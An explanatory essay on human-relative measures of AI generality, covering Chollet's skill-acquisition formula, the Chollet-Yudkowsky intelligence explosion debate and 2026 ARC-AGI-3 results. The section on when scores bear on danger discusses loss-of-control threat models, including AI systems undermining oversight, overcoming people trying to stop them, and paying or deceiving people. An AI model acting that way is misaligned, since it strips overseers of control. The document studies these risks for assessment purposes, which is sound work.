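# Human-relative measures of AI generality and the risk from AI with non-human abilities

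## Human-relative generality, real-world capability and power

Human-relative generality is how widely and how efficiently an artificial intelligence (AI) system can learn or do the things people can, judged against the knowledge people start life with or against how well people perform. Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which several AI companies have made their goal, use a comparison like this. *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts* (2025), an overview by the AI evaluation group METR, quotes several. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and a scale from Google DeepMind runs from matching unskilled people to outperforming every skilled person. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a well-known family of puzzle tests for AI, defines AGI in its *ARC-AGI Series* as a system that matches the learning efficiency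 of humans.

Comparing AI systems with people is a reasonable way to track progress in a field that set out to imitate them, but it is less clear whether the comparison also tracks danger. A system might do badly by any human standard of breadth and still do one thing well enough to cause great harm. However, great harm is difficult to cause, and may require the same flexible handling of new situations that human-relative tests try to measure. How reassuring a low score should be therefore depends on what the tests measure and which harm is being considered.

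### Core knowledge priors

Babies a few months old expect a ball that rolls behind a sofa to still exist, and a toy car that rolls towards a wall to stop there rather than pass through. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) attributes such expectations to "core knowledge", a set of mental systems that work automatically from birth and guide later learning. Infants cannot report what they expect, so psychologists time how long they look at things, because they look longer when something has changed. In one experiment that Spelke describes, four-month-olds watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a screen. They took the two visible ends for a single rod if the ends moved back and forth together, but showed no expectation either way if the rod stood still.

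In machine learning, a prior is an assumption that a learner makes before seeing any data. Core knowledge priors are basic assumptions about objects, number, space and agents that, according to developmental psychologists, people have from infancy. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, counted four systems and perhaps a fifth, and Spelke now counts at least six, including places and social beings. Psychologists also dispute whether people are born with these concepts or learn them early, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Test designers don't need to settle this dispute. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the ARC Prize Foundation's yearly contest, relies only on the weaker claim that children typically have these concepts before the age of four and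 that all people share them.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes the case for building tests on this foundation. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and the abilities that let them learn it would also have let them learn many other things. A chess program may play well because engineers wrote rules for it or because it practised on an enormous number of games, and in that case we can't infer from its skill what else it could learn. Because developers can increase a system's skill by giving it more built-in knowledge or data, Chollet proposes measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead, meaning how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, and gives a formula for it.

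That kind of measurement requires test-takers to start with the same relevant knowledge. A test in written English would favour people who read English and machines trained on a lot of it. Core knowledge is the only knowledge a designer can assume every human test-taker has. Chollet's own test therefore uses small coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after some transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. A recent successor, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses short games without instructions. Its designers allow objects, basic geometry, simple physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. They exclude letters, numerals, recognizable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

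Chollet measures generality relative to people because the tasks that matter to people are the only range we can at present assess meaningfully. He does not hold that human intelligence is the only kind, or that it is general in any absolute sense. He observes that people can find a near-shortest route through a small set of points almost at a glance, but do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules at finding the longest route.

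He also sets two conditions that matter when a score is used as evidence about danger. A benchmark should come with statistical evidence of how well it predicts success at real-world tasks, and systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. Today's language models arguably fail the second condition, because they learn from a large part of what people have written. A low score from such a model may show that it learns unfamiliar things inefficiently, but it is little evidence of what the model can do with what it has already learned.

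### An invented grain trader

Real-world capability is what a system can get done in practice, regardless of how it acquired the skill. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes in the world, including against resistance (philosophers and computer scientists have offered more formal definitions). A hypothetical system shows how much capability and power can differ from generality.

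Suppose a trading firm trains a program on forty years of harvests, shipping records and grain prices. The program can't solve a grid puzzle that a ten-year-old can, or learn a new card game from an afternoon's practice, but it trades grain better than any person or bank. It has almost no human-relative generality but very high real-world capability in one domain.

The program's power depends on how it is deployed. On a sealed computer with only old prices, it has none. With a modest account and a supervisor who can close it, the program makes money, but anyone who objects can put a stop to that. If the firm's owner had enormous credit and directed the trading, the owner could use the same skill to push the price of bread beyond the reach of poor families in countries that import wheat, and to outbid governments that tried to prevent it. The profits would buy companies, lawyers and political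 influence. The program is the same in each case, but in the last its narrow skill leads to broad power because money and food can be exchanged for so many other things, and because a person can make those exchanges, such as hiring a lawyer, when the program cannot.

### Two ways to be alien

Mitchell's essay uses the term "alien intelligences", which AI researchers often apply to language models. For the purpose of assessing danger, an alien mind is a system whose pattern of strengths or way of generalizing differs greatly from a person's. Such a system need not be conscious. The two kinds of difference are separate, and they lead assessors to make different mistakes.

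One is an uneven, or "jagged", profile of abilities. Helen Toner's October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives the example of leading models from a year earlier, which answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions correctly but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. (Researchers have since tried to express such unevenness as an index.) This unevenness makes it unreliable to infer one ability from another. The inference is fairly sound for people, since those who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the rest. But an assessor who applied it to those models would have seen them fail on the crossing lines and wrongly concluded that they had no ability in chemistry. Assessors can avoid this error by testing the ability they are worried about, though doing so is laborious.

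*ARC-AGI-3* calls "jagged" an imprecise description. It argues that current reasoning models do well wherever the underlying model knows enough about the field and the field has an exact way to check answers. Toner also lists ease of checking as a cause of unevenness, along with factors such as whether the work is physical and whether an adversary is trying to make the system fail. If this is roughly right, the spikes (single abilities far above the rest) are at least partly predictable. They should appear first in fields like programming, where answers are easy to check and developers have reason to pay for the data.

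The other peculiarity is that models generalize in ways that people do not. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave 480 simple grid puzzles to three reasoning models of that year and asked each model to state its rule as well as its answer. In one puzzle, the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. Those numbers were arbitrary codes for entering the grids as text. The model's rule fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

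Such rules often gave the right answer. OpenAI's o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles in text form, against 73% for people, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or mistaken rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because people saw pictures where the models saw numbers, and roughly a fifth of the rules that people gave with correct answers were too unclear to classify. Still, the gap is wide, and it shows that a system can pass a direct test of the relevant ability and may still do something unforeseen on the next case because it learned a different rule. Assessors therefore have to vary the material in ways that would not trouble a person. Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay in The Yale Review, describes a word problem about a boy picking kiwis, to which researchers added the irrelevant detail that five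 of the fruits were smaller than average. All the models they tried did substantially worse on problems altered in this way.

A model may generalize in an unfamiliar way and still generalize well. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles around sixteen concepts such as "inside and outside". In models' internal representations, the puzzles clustered by operation (recolouring, removing, moving) far more than by concept, and the clusters held across quite different scenes. This looks like real abstraction, but organized by operation rather than by the intended concepts. It is unclear how much this differs from the way people would group the puzzles. A human annotator picked the intended concept for nearly 97% of them, but chose from a list of the sixteen labels, so the result is weak evidence that people would sort the puzzles by concept unprompted.

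Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s, showed both peculiarities. He seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, and a commission judged the ability genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. Hans could not count, but he had considerable skill at reading tiny movements in a human face, which nobody had thought to test.

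### When a score bears on danger

A low test score is evidence of low danger only if the harm requires the ability being tested. For a high score to be evidence of high danger, that ability must be sufficient to cause the harm when combined with access (to networks, money or materials) and a motive, whether a person's or the system's own.

Whether both conditions hold depends on the harm in question. The grain-trading program fails every puzzle, but this is no evidence that it couldn't engineer a wheat shortage, because no step of that scheme requires solving puzzles. The same failure would be a good reason to worry less about the program evading investigators who kept changing their methods.

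Developers already reason in this way. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes tests of dangerous capabilities, which developers typically use to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks an ability that misuse would require. The argument is only as strong as the match between the tests and the threat, and a general test of learning isn't designed to match a particular threat. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) would treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself. They add that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes provide an ability the model lacks. This considerably shortens the list of abilities the model itself must have.

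A low score sometimes reflects the conditions of the test rather than a missing ability. When Beger and colleagues showed o3 the puzzles as pictures, it produced the correct grid 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time. It had found more of the rules than its score suggested but could not carry all of them out.

Misuse by people and loss of control can require different abilities from the system. In misuse, a person picks the target, notices when the plan is failing and improvises. The system only has to provide what that person lacks, and one exceptional ability may be enough. Breadth still matters, since an unskilled user needs more help than an expert. Shevlane and colleagues point out that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail to cause extreme harm, and they consider more capable models riskier partly because such models excel at a wider range of tasks.

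Loss of control means that AI systems operate beyond human oversight. METR describes a range from people passively giving up oversight to systems actively undermining it. A system that undermined oversight would have to cope with obstacles nobody had prepared it for, including people trying to stop it. Shevlane and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities includes planning that adapts to unexpected obstacles and adversaries and carries over to new settings without much trial and error. *ARC-AGI-3* aims to measure something similar, using games in which the player must explore, discover the goal and plan without instructions. The case that a human-relative test measures a necessary ability is strongest here, although a system able to pay or deceive people could use some of their adaptability in place of its own.

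The claim fails when people give up oversight voluntarily, and a lack of skill with novelty can then even add to the danger. Suppose governments and merchants hand the world's grain trade to the invented program because it has done so well for so long. The program needs no skill with novelty to end up in charge, but without that skill it becomes dangerous in the first year that brings a drought unlike any in its forty years of records.

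## Chollet's measure of intelligence and the dispute over an intelligence explosion

In 2019, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published an exact mathematical definition of skill-acquisition efficiency. Two systems with the same skill can receive very different scores under this definition, which matters to anyone using the score as evidence about danger. Chollet had argued in 2017 that all intelligence is specialized and that machines will not improve themselves explosively. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of risks from advanced AI, wrote a detailed reply. Chollet's choice of tasks for his measure rests on a more careful version of his 2017 argument.

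### The formula

Chollet attributes intelligence to a learner and skill to the program it produces. The learner, which he calls an "intelligent system", trains on a task and generates a "skill program", a fixed set of abilities that is then used in new situations within the same task. When engineers train a neural network to play a video game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program.

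Chollet needs a common unit to compare what a learner started with, what it saw and what it had to work out. He takes one from algorithmic information theory, where the complexity of a string of bits, *H*(*s*), is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program outputs them. For a list of a million coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself. *H*(*a*|*b*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *a* when given *b*.

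Let *S* be the shortest program that solves a task to the required standard. Chollet defines three quantities, each as a fraction of *H*(*S*):

- Priors, *P*: how much of *S* the system contains before training, or (*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|initial system)) / *H*(*S*).
- Experience, *E*: how much relevant new information the training data offer. At each step this is the amount by which the data could reduce an ideal learner's uncertainty about *S*, given the system's current state, and *E* adds up the steps.
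- Generalization difficulty, *GD*: how much of *S* is still missing when one has both the initial system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. (Chollet's wording describes this as the fraction "explained" by those two things, but his formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained.)

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees the label "false" at −0.75 and "true" at 0.15, and the shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero". The next point, −0.1, is also "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labeled it correctly. Preparing for uncertain future cases takes more information than fitting the data already seen.

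With some subscripts left out, and a small *p* for probability, the whole measure is:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

*T* is a task, and the scope is the set of tasks the evaluator cares about. θ is the skill level at which a task counts as solved, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. *C* is a curriculum, or course of training. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system to θ, each weighted by its probability *p*, so a learner that succeeds half the time loses roughly half its score. The fraction divides the difficulty of the task by all the information the system had about it, whether built in or learned.

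Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure of intelligence exactly, because its formula uses algorithmic complexity, which no program can compute for every string. Chollet hopes for computable approximations. His own grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), do not use the formula. A system's score is the fraction of puzzles it solves, and neither the system nor its developers should have seen those puzzles before.

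### Three programs that forecast wheat prices

Suppose two programs, Quick and Slow, learn to forecast wheat prices, and each ends up right nine times in ten. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the scope contain only this task, let its value ω be 1, and let training always succeed. The score is then 0.9 × *GD* / (*P* + *E*). Both programs start with a tenth of the solution built in (*P* = 0.1) and face a generalization difficulty of 0.4 (*GD* = 0.4). Quick learns from a few seasons of records, while Slow has to go over the same kind of information repeatedly. Slow's experience (*E*) can rise far above 1, because information it fails to absorb is still new to it the next time and counts again. A third program, Ready-made, contains a complete solution that its engineers wrote.

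| Program | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Slow | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 79.9 | 0.0045 |
| Ready-made | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Quick scores a hundred times as high as Slow, and Ready-made scores zero. But any of the three could help an aid agency buy grain before a shortage or help a speculator hoard it. Anyone who wants the skill needs only the finished skill program, which is easy to copy, so Slow's developer pays for its long training only once.

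Chollet designed his measure to guide research into flexible AI, not to assess danger. He says that many other definitions of intelligence may be valid. When he mentions "risk efficiency", he means the risk of harm to the learner while it gathers experience.

The formula would also be poor at detecting spikes in ability. Each task has a set threshold, so a program that forecasts far better than any person scores no higher than one that just passes. (Chollet gives a second version, based on the highest skill a system can reach, in which the extra skill does count.) The score is also an average, so if the scope contains a thousand tasks and a program can do only one of them, its score on that task is divided by a thousand. An evaluator could give dangerous tasks a high value ω, but the result would still depend on how efficiently the system had learned them.

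Efficiency does affect how much harm a system can do when circumstances keep changing. If a government responds to the speculator by closing ports and rewriting export rules, Quick needs only a few weeks of new prices to adapt, while Slow may need more data than will ever exist under the new rules. Chollet made the same distinction when Patel asked him, in the June 2024 interview *Francois Chollet*, whether intelligence matters if machines can do most jobs without it. Chollet answered that memorization can automate almost anything as long as nothing changes, and that a system can reach any level of skill without intelligence if someone can describe the problem and its solution precisely. Intelligence becomes necessary, he said, with change, novelty and uncertainty. He gave insects as an example of creatures that get by without it, since many of them run on behaviour that evolution has written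 into their genes. Insects may therefore be less dangerous in unfamiliar surroundings, but a swarm of locusts can still strip a province of its crops.

### No Free Lunch and the choice of human tasks

Someone has to choose the scope of tasks over which a measure of intelligence is defined. For general intelligence, that scope can't be every possible task, because of the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. The theorems show that all problem-solving methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem gets equal weight. For example, there are eight possible sequences of three coin flips, and whatever the first two flips are, the third is heads in one sequence and tails in another. If all eight sequences are equally likely, someone who always bets that a streak will continue wins half the time, and so does someone who always bets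 that it will end. One method of prediction can beat another only if some sequences are more likely than others.

Chollet concludes that learning from data requires assumptions about the data. Core knowledge priors therefore enable people to learn quickly rather than restricting their ability to do so. He also concludes that generality always refers to some range of problems. He grants that "every possible problem" is a poor description of our universe, whose physical laws make some problems much more common than others. The theorems alone therefore can't establish how general human intelligence is.

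Chollet argues by analogy with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for life on the savanna and can also climb Everest and swim the Channel, but they would not survive on Venus or almost anywhere else in the universe. He thinks minds are similar. People can learn linear algebra and the piano, which their distant ancestors had no use for, but they are bad at planning many years ahead and at multiplying ten-digit numbers. They solve shape-packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

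Chollet therefore defines generality as the ability to handle new tasks within the range of human experience. He uses "universality" for the ability to handle any task that one could practically tackle in our universe, and he rejects it as a goal. He disagrees here with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose "universal intelligence" places every agent on one absolute scale. Chollet's examples mostly concern unaided individuals. He acknowledges that people become more general when they work together or use tools, but considers the gain incremental.

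This is a sensible choice for tracking progress towards human-like AI, but it leaves a gap for anyone judging danger. A test meant to be fair to both people and machines has to leave out tasks that no person can do, even those that matter a great deal to people, such as predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Chollet observes that people are slow to recognize intelligence in unfamiliar forms. In 2019 he also saw no reason to treat human efficiency as an upper limit, and allowed that someone might build systems with a broader scope than ours.

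### The 2017 exchange

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965 (Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The philosopher David Thorstad lists David Chalmers, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell among those who have defended similar ideas.

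Chollet's essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* rejects Good's conclusion. In his view, intelligence is the ability to solve particular problems in a particular setting, and it depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain. He argues that improving the brain alone soon stops helping, just as a faster conveyor belt does little for a factory if nothing else speeds up. Most human problem-solving ability lies outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions. Civilization has used these to develop better ones for thousands of years, at a roughly steady pace, and Chollet expects AI to become part of this process without fundamentally changing it.

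Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The reply quotes Chollet's essay passage by passage and gives its title as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky considers only whether Chollet's arguments against an explosion are valid, and does not try to make the whole case for one.

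### Coins, octopuses and the Moon

In the essay, Chollet cited the No Free Lunch theorem as proof that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He wrote that human intelligence is specialized in being human, just as an octopus's intelligence is specialized in being an octopus.

Yudkowsky accepts the theorems but denies that they matter in a world with regularities. His example is Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of landing heads. This is one half before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Someone who considers every sequence of flips equally likely can't learn like this. After a thousand heads in a row, they must still give the next flip a one-half probability of landing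 heads, because they consider a thousand heads followed by a tail exactly as likely as a thousand and one heads.

Laplace's rule needs no prior knowledge of the coin. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, then after a couple of hundred flips the rule predicts about as well as a method with that figure built in. It also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, where the built-in 73% is useless, and on a fair coin it does only slightly worse than a method that assumes 50%. People are more general than Laplace's rule. They notice when heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, whereas the rule would only estimate that a third of the flips are heads. Solomonoff induction is more general still. It is an idealized method that considers every pattern a computer could generate and favours the simple ones, though no real computer could run it. Yudkowsky concludes that some methods are more general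 than others in the kind of world we live in, and that the theorems do not rule out a machine more general than a person.

He applies the same reasoning to the octopus. He writes that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't because human intelligence solves a much broader problem. The Moon has no air, but what people learned about physics on Earth still holds there.

Yudkowsky is right about the No Free Lunch theorems. Chollet accepts in his 2019 paper that the theorems' assumption doesn't fit our universe, and his claim there that generality has a scope is much weaker than the claim that generality does not exist. By his 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet was saying that humans do have general intelligence, which he described as the ability to master any problem quickly from very little data. Yudkowsky later wrote in an online discussion that he had easily refuted Chollet's reading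 of the theorems. Another participant took no side on the theorems but agreed that the arguments in Chollet's essay did not establish its conclusion. That participant thought Yudkowsky was also more confident in his own conclusion than the evidence justified.

The Moon landings show that human abilities extend far beyond the conditions in which they evolved, but they don't show how much of this range is due to the individual brain. Putting twelve men on the Moon took hundreds of thousands of people, centuries of recorded physics, and spacesuits that supplied air.

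### Brains and civilization

Chollet thought the brain contributes much less to intelligence than believers in an explosion suppose. Children who grow up without human company never develop normal human abilities. A human brain in an octopus's body might not learn to control eight arms before it died. People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world, as we would expect if the brain mattered most.

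In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky argues that none of this puts a limit on machines. Human children have nearly always grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop alone, and their absence doesn't show that such a mind is impossible. The human brain in an octopus's body might adapt after enough practice. Even if it couldn't, a person at a console could probably learn to steer an eight-armed robot, as people learn to fly aeroplanes. A mind needs some experience to learn to control a new body, but it may need days rather than decades. Geniuses have brains of nearly the same size and design as everyone else's, so their achievements don't show what a different kind of mind could do, just as the range of ability among chimpanzees would never have led anyone to predict rockets.

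The argument from geniuses is the weakest of Chollet's three, for the reason Yudkowsky gives. However, the comparison with chimpanzees does not isolate the brain's effect, because people with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years without building rockets. Culture can't be the whole explanation, since chimpanzees raised in human homes never learned to talk. A human brain and a human culture both seem necessary. But Chollet's point about culture is now somewhat weaker, because language models train on a large part of what people have written, so an AI can absorb much of a culture's knowledge without growing up in it.

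Yudkowsky's main evidence that machines can outdo a whole civilization is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed all the knowledge of the game that people had accumulated over many centuries. He also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. Yudkowsky thinks this suggests that human brains combine inefficiently, so a machine might not need the brainpower of a whole civilization to outdo it.

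AlphaGo Zero fits both men's theories. By Chollet's measure it resembles Slow, since it needed far more games than any person plays in a lifetime. It still learned within days, because a computer can simulate Go exactly and every game has a clear winner. Whether inefficient learning slows a machine down therefore depends on where its experience comes from. Programs can generate Go games, mathematical proofs and runs of code in great numbers, but not harvests or drug trials. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for a crop to grow or a trial to finish.

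Chollet later restated his view in a post, calling intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Raising it, he writes, is like making a ball rounder, and past a certain point there is little roundness left to gain. According to Towell, who quotes and criticizes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet thinks people are already close to this point and can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, through external tools.

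Towell replies that a person with a notebook can store 500 variables but think about only seven or so at once, whereas AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, takes account of thousands of interactions at once. This is plausible, although Towell cites no experiment that ties the difficulty of protein folding to human working memory. Towell also claims that the No Free Lunch theorems guarantee human weakness at problems evolution never posed. This repeats Chollet's 2017 mistake, since the theorems guarantee nothing about the problems our world contains. In any case, a system can be powerful even if its efficiency is limited. AlphaFold learned from a large database of protein shapes that scientists had worked out in the laboratory, so its skill is the kind that Chollet says developers can produce with data.

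### How fast the loop runs

Chollet's remaining argument is that self-improving systems are common and do not grow explosively. Armies conquer land that supports larger armies, investors reinvest their profits, and scientists build better instruments for science. In each case, he wrote, bottlenecks and opposition limit growth to a straight line or an S-curve. He judged that physics had advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the half-century before. He also held that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

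In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky points out that world economic output has grown exponentially for a long time despite bottlenecks. He agrees that recent science has advanced at a roughly steady pace, but blames badly run institutions. He also objects to treating all feedback loops alike, since the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb is a feedback loop that ends almost at once. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, he expects that delays elsewhere would reduce the gain, perhaps to a factor of fifty, but not cancel it.

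Economic growth refutes the claim that no complex system can grow exponentially, but it is weak evidence for an explosion because the world economy takes decades to double. Both men accept that bottlenecks exist, but they disagree about how much growth those bottlenecks still allow. Answering that question requires measurements, which nobody had in 2017.

In a report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, commissioned in 2026, METR has since estimated that the company's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, and that the company was about to sell shares to the public. If METR is roughly right, human labour was a bottleneck after all. But a single doubling of speed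 would make progress faster while leaving it linear. An explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, and one year's figures aren't enough to establish that.

Experts were still divided over an intelligence explosion in the autumn of 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that automating AI research could set one off. A day earlier, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, had published a sceptic's view.

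Such a loop might not need much intelligence in Chollet's sense. He told Patel in 2024 that programmers deal with novelty all the time, and that if a language model did a programmer's job, people could probably tell on the first day. By May 2026, as Salvaggio notes, Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote 80% of the code merged into the company's products and systems. Either the models had become better at handling novelty, or much of programming involves less novelty than Chollet thought. If the second explanation is right, AI could speed up AI research a good deal while still learning inefficiently. Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this in 2017, when he wrote that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses do not, and that anyone who would rather not describe that as a gap in intelligence could "call it what you like".

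## ARC-AGI-3: from below 1% to better than the human baseline in 2026

The best AI models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. The test is a set of simple video games, and at least two people finished each one within half an hour without training. By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish nearly all of them, usually in fewer moves than a typical successful human player. The test is a rough practical counterpart to Chollet's formula because it measures how much experience a system needs before it succeeds at something new.

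### The games and their human testers

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The foundation has published 25 as a demonstration, reserves 55 for its yearly contest, and uses the other 55 for its official scores of commercial models. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The only guidance is that this is a game and the goal is to win. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket, that another pours paint, and that the aim is to copy a pattern in the top left corner. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

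The designers used only core knowledge priors and tried to make each game unlike existing video games and unlike the others. The *ARC-AGI-3* technical report describes how they checked for similarity between games. Two games were too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level at their first attempt. The slogan "Humans score 100%" in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) refers to this condition, not to the average person's score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, which are easier than the private ones, and only 145 of those attempts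 reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another.

### How the scoring works

A model's score on a level depends on how many moves it makes compared with people. The human baseline, *h*, is the number of moves made by the middle player among those who completed the level on first seeing it. If the model makes *a* moves, then:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

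A model that makes 20 moves where the baseline is 10 scores 25% on that level, and one that makes 100 moves would score 1%. In practice, the foundation stops a model once it has made five times as many moves as the baseline, to save money. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them.

Later levels have more weight: level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 moves. A model makes 10 moves on each of the first three levels, 20 on the fourth and 5 on the fifth. The fifth level would be worth 400% without the cap, but with the cap it is worth 115%. The score for the game is

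$$\frac{1(1) + 2(1) + 3(1) + 4(0.25) + 5(1.15)}{15} = \frac{12.75}{15} = 85\%$$

If the model had only equalled the baseline on the last level, it would have scored 80%. Beating people can therefore make up for a weak level elsewhere in the same game. It can't raise a game above 100%, however, or make up for an unfinished level: ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a model that fails only the last of five levels and can score at most 66.7%. A model that is twice as efficient as people on every level gets the same 100% as one that merely equals them. (The formula printed in the technical report would allow up to 132% on a level, but the report's text and the scoring guide both give 115%.)

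### Scores from March to November

The table shows how quickly scores rose. A harness is the software that controls what information a model receives and retains during a test, and what actions it can take. The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, while a provider's harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed for that model.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
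|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Standard |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider's |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.4% | Not stated |
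| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Not stated |

The June record, announced in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lasted little more than a month. Opus 5 then finished five public games that no model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The later scores, from ARC Prize's *Results*, show uneven progress across developers. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10% in late September, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4% in October.

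According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra also made fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It ran at its highest reasoning setting in its provider's harness. The baseline is demanding because it excludes everyone who failed the level.

People still cost far less than the AI runs. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, and the 62.7% run cost $26,098. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they finished.

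### Why early models failed and Astra succeeded

ARC Prize records every move a model makes and what the model wrote about it. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff used AI coding tools to compare 160 of these recordings with correct strategies, then checked the findings by hand.

Most often, the models noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern. Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that belonged to those games. Their knowledge of those games hindered them, whereas Chollet had worried that extra knowledge would inflate a machine's score.

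Winning a level could reinforce a model's mistaken theory of the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 moves on the false theory that clicking teleported the character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. GPT-5.5 had almost the opposite weakness, failing to act on a correct theory. In a game based on mirrored movement, it described the mirror effect correctly but then went on considering Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

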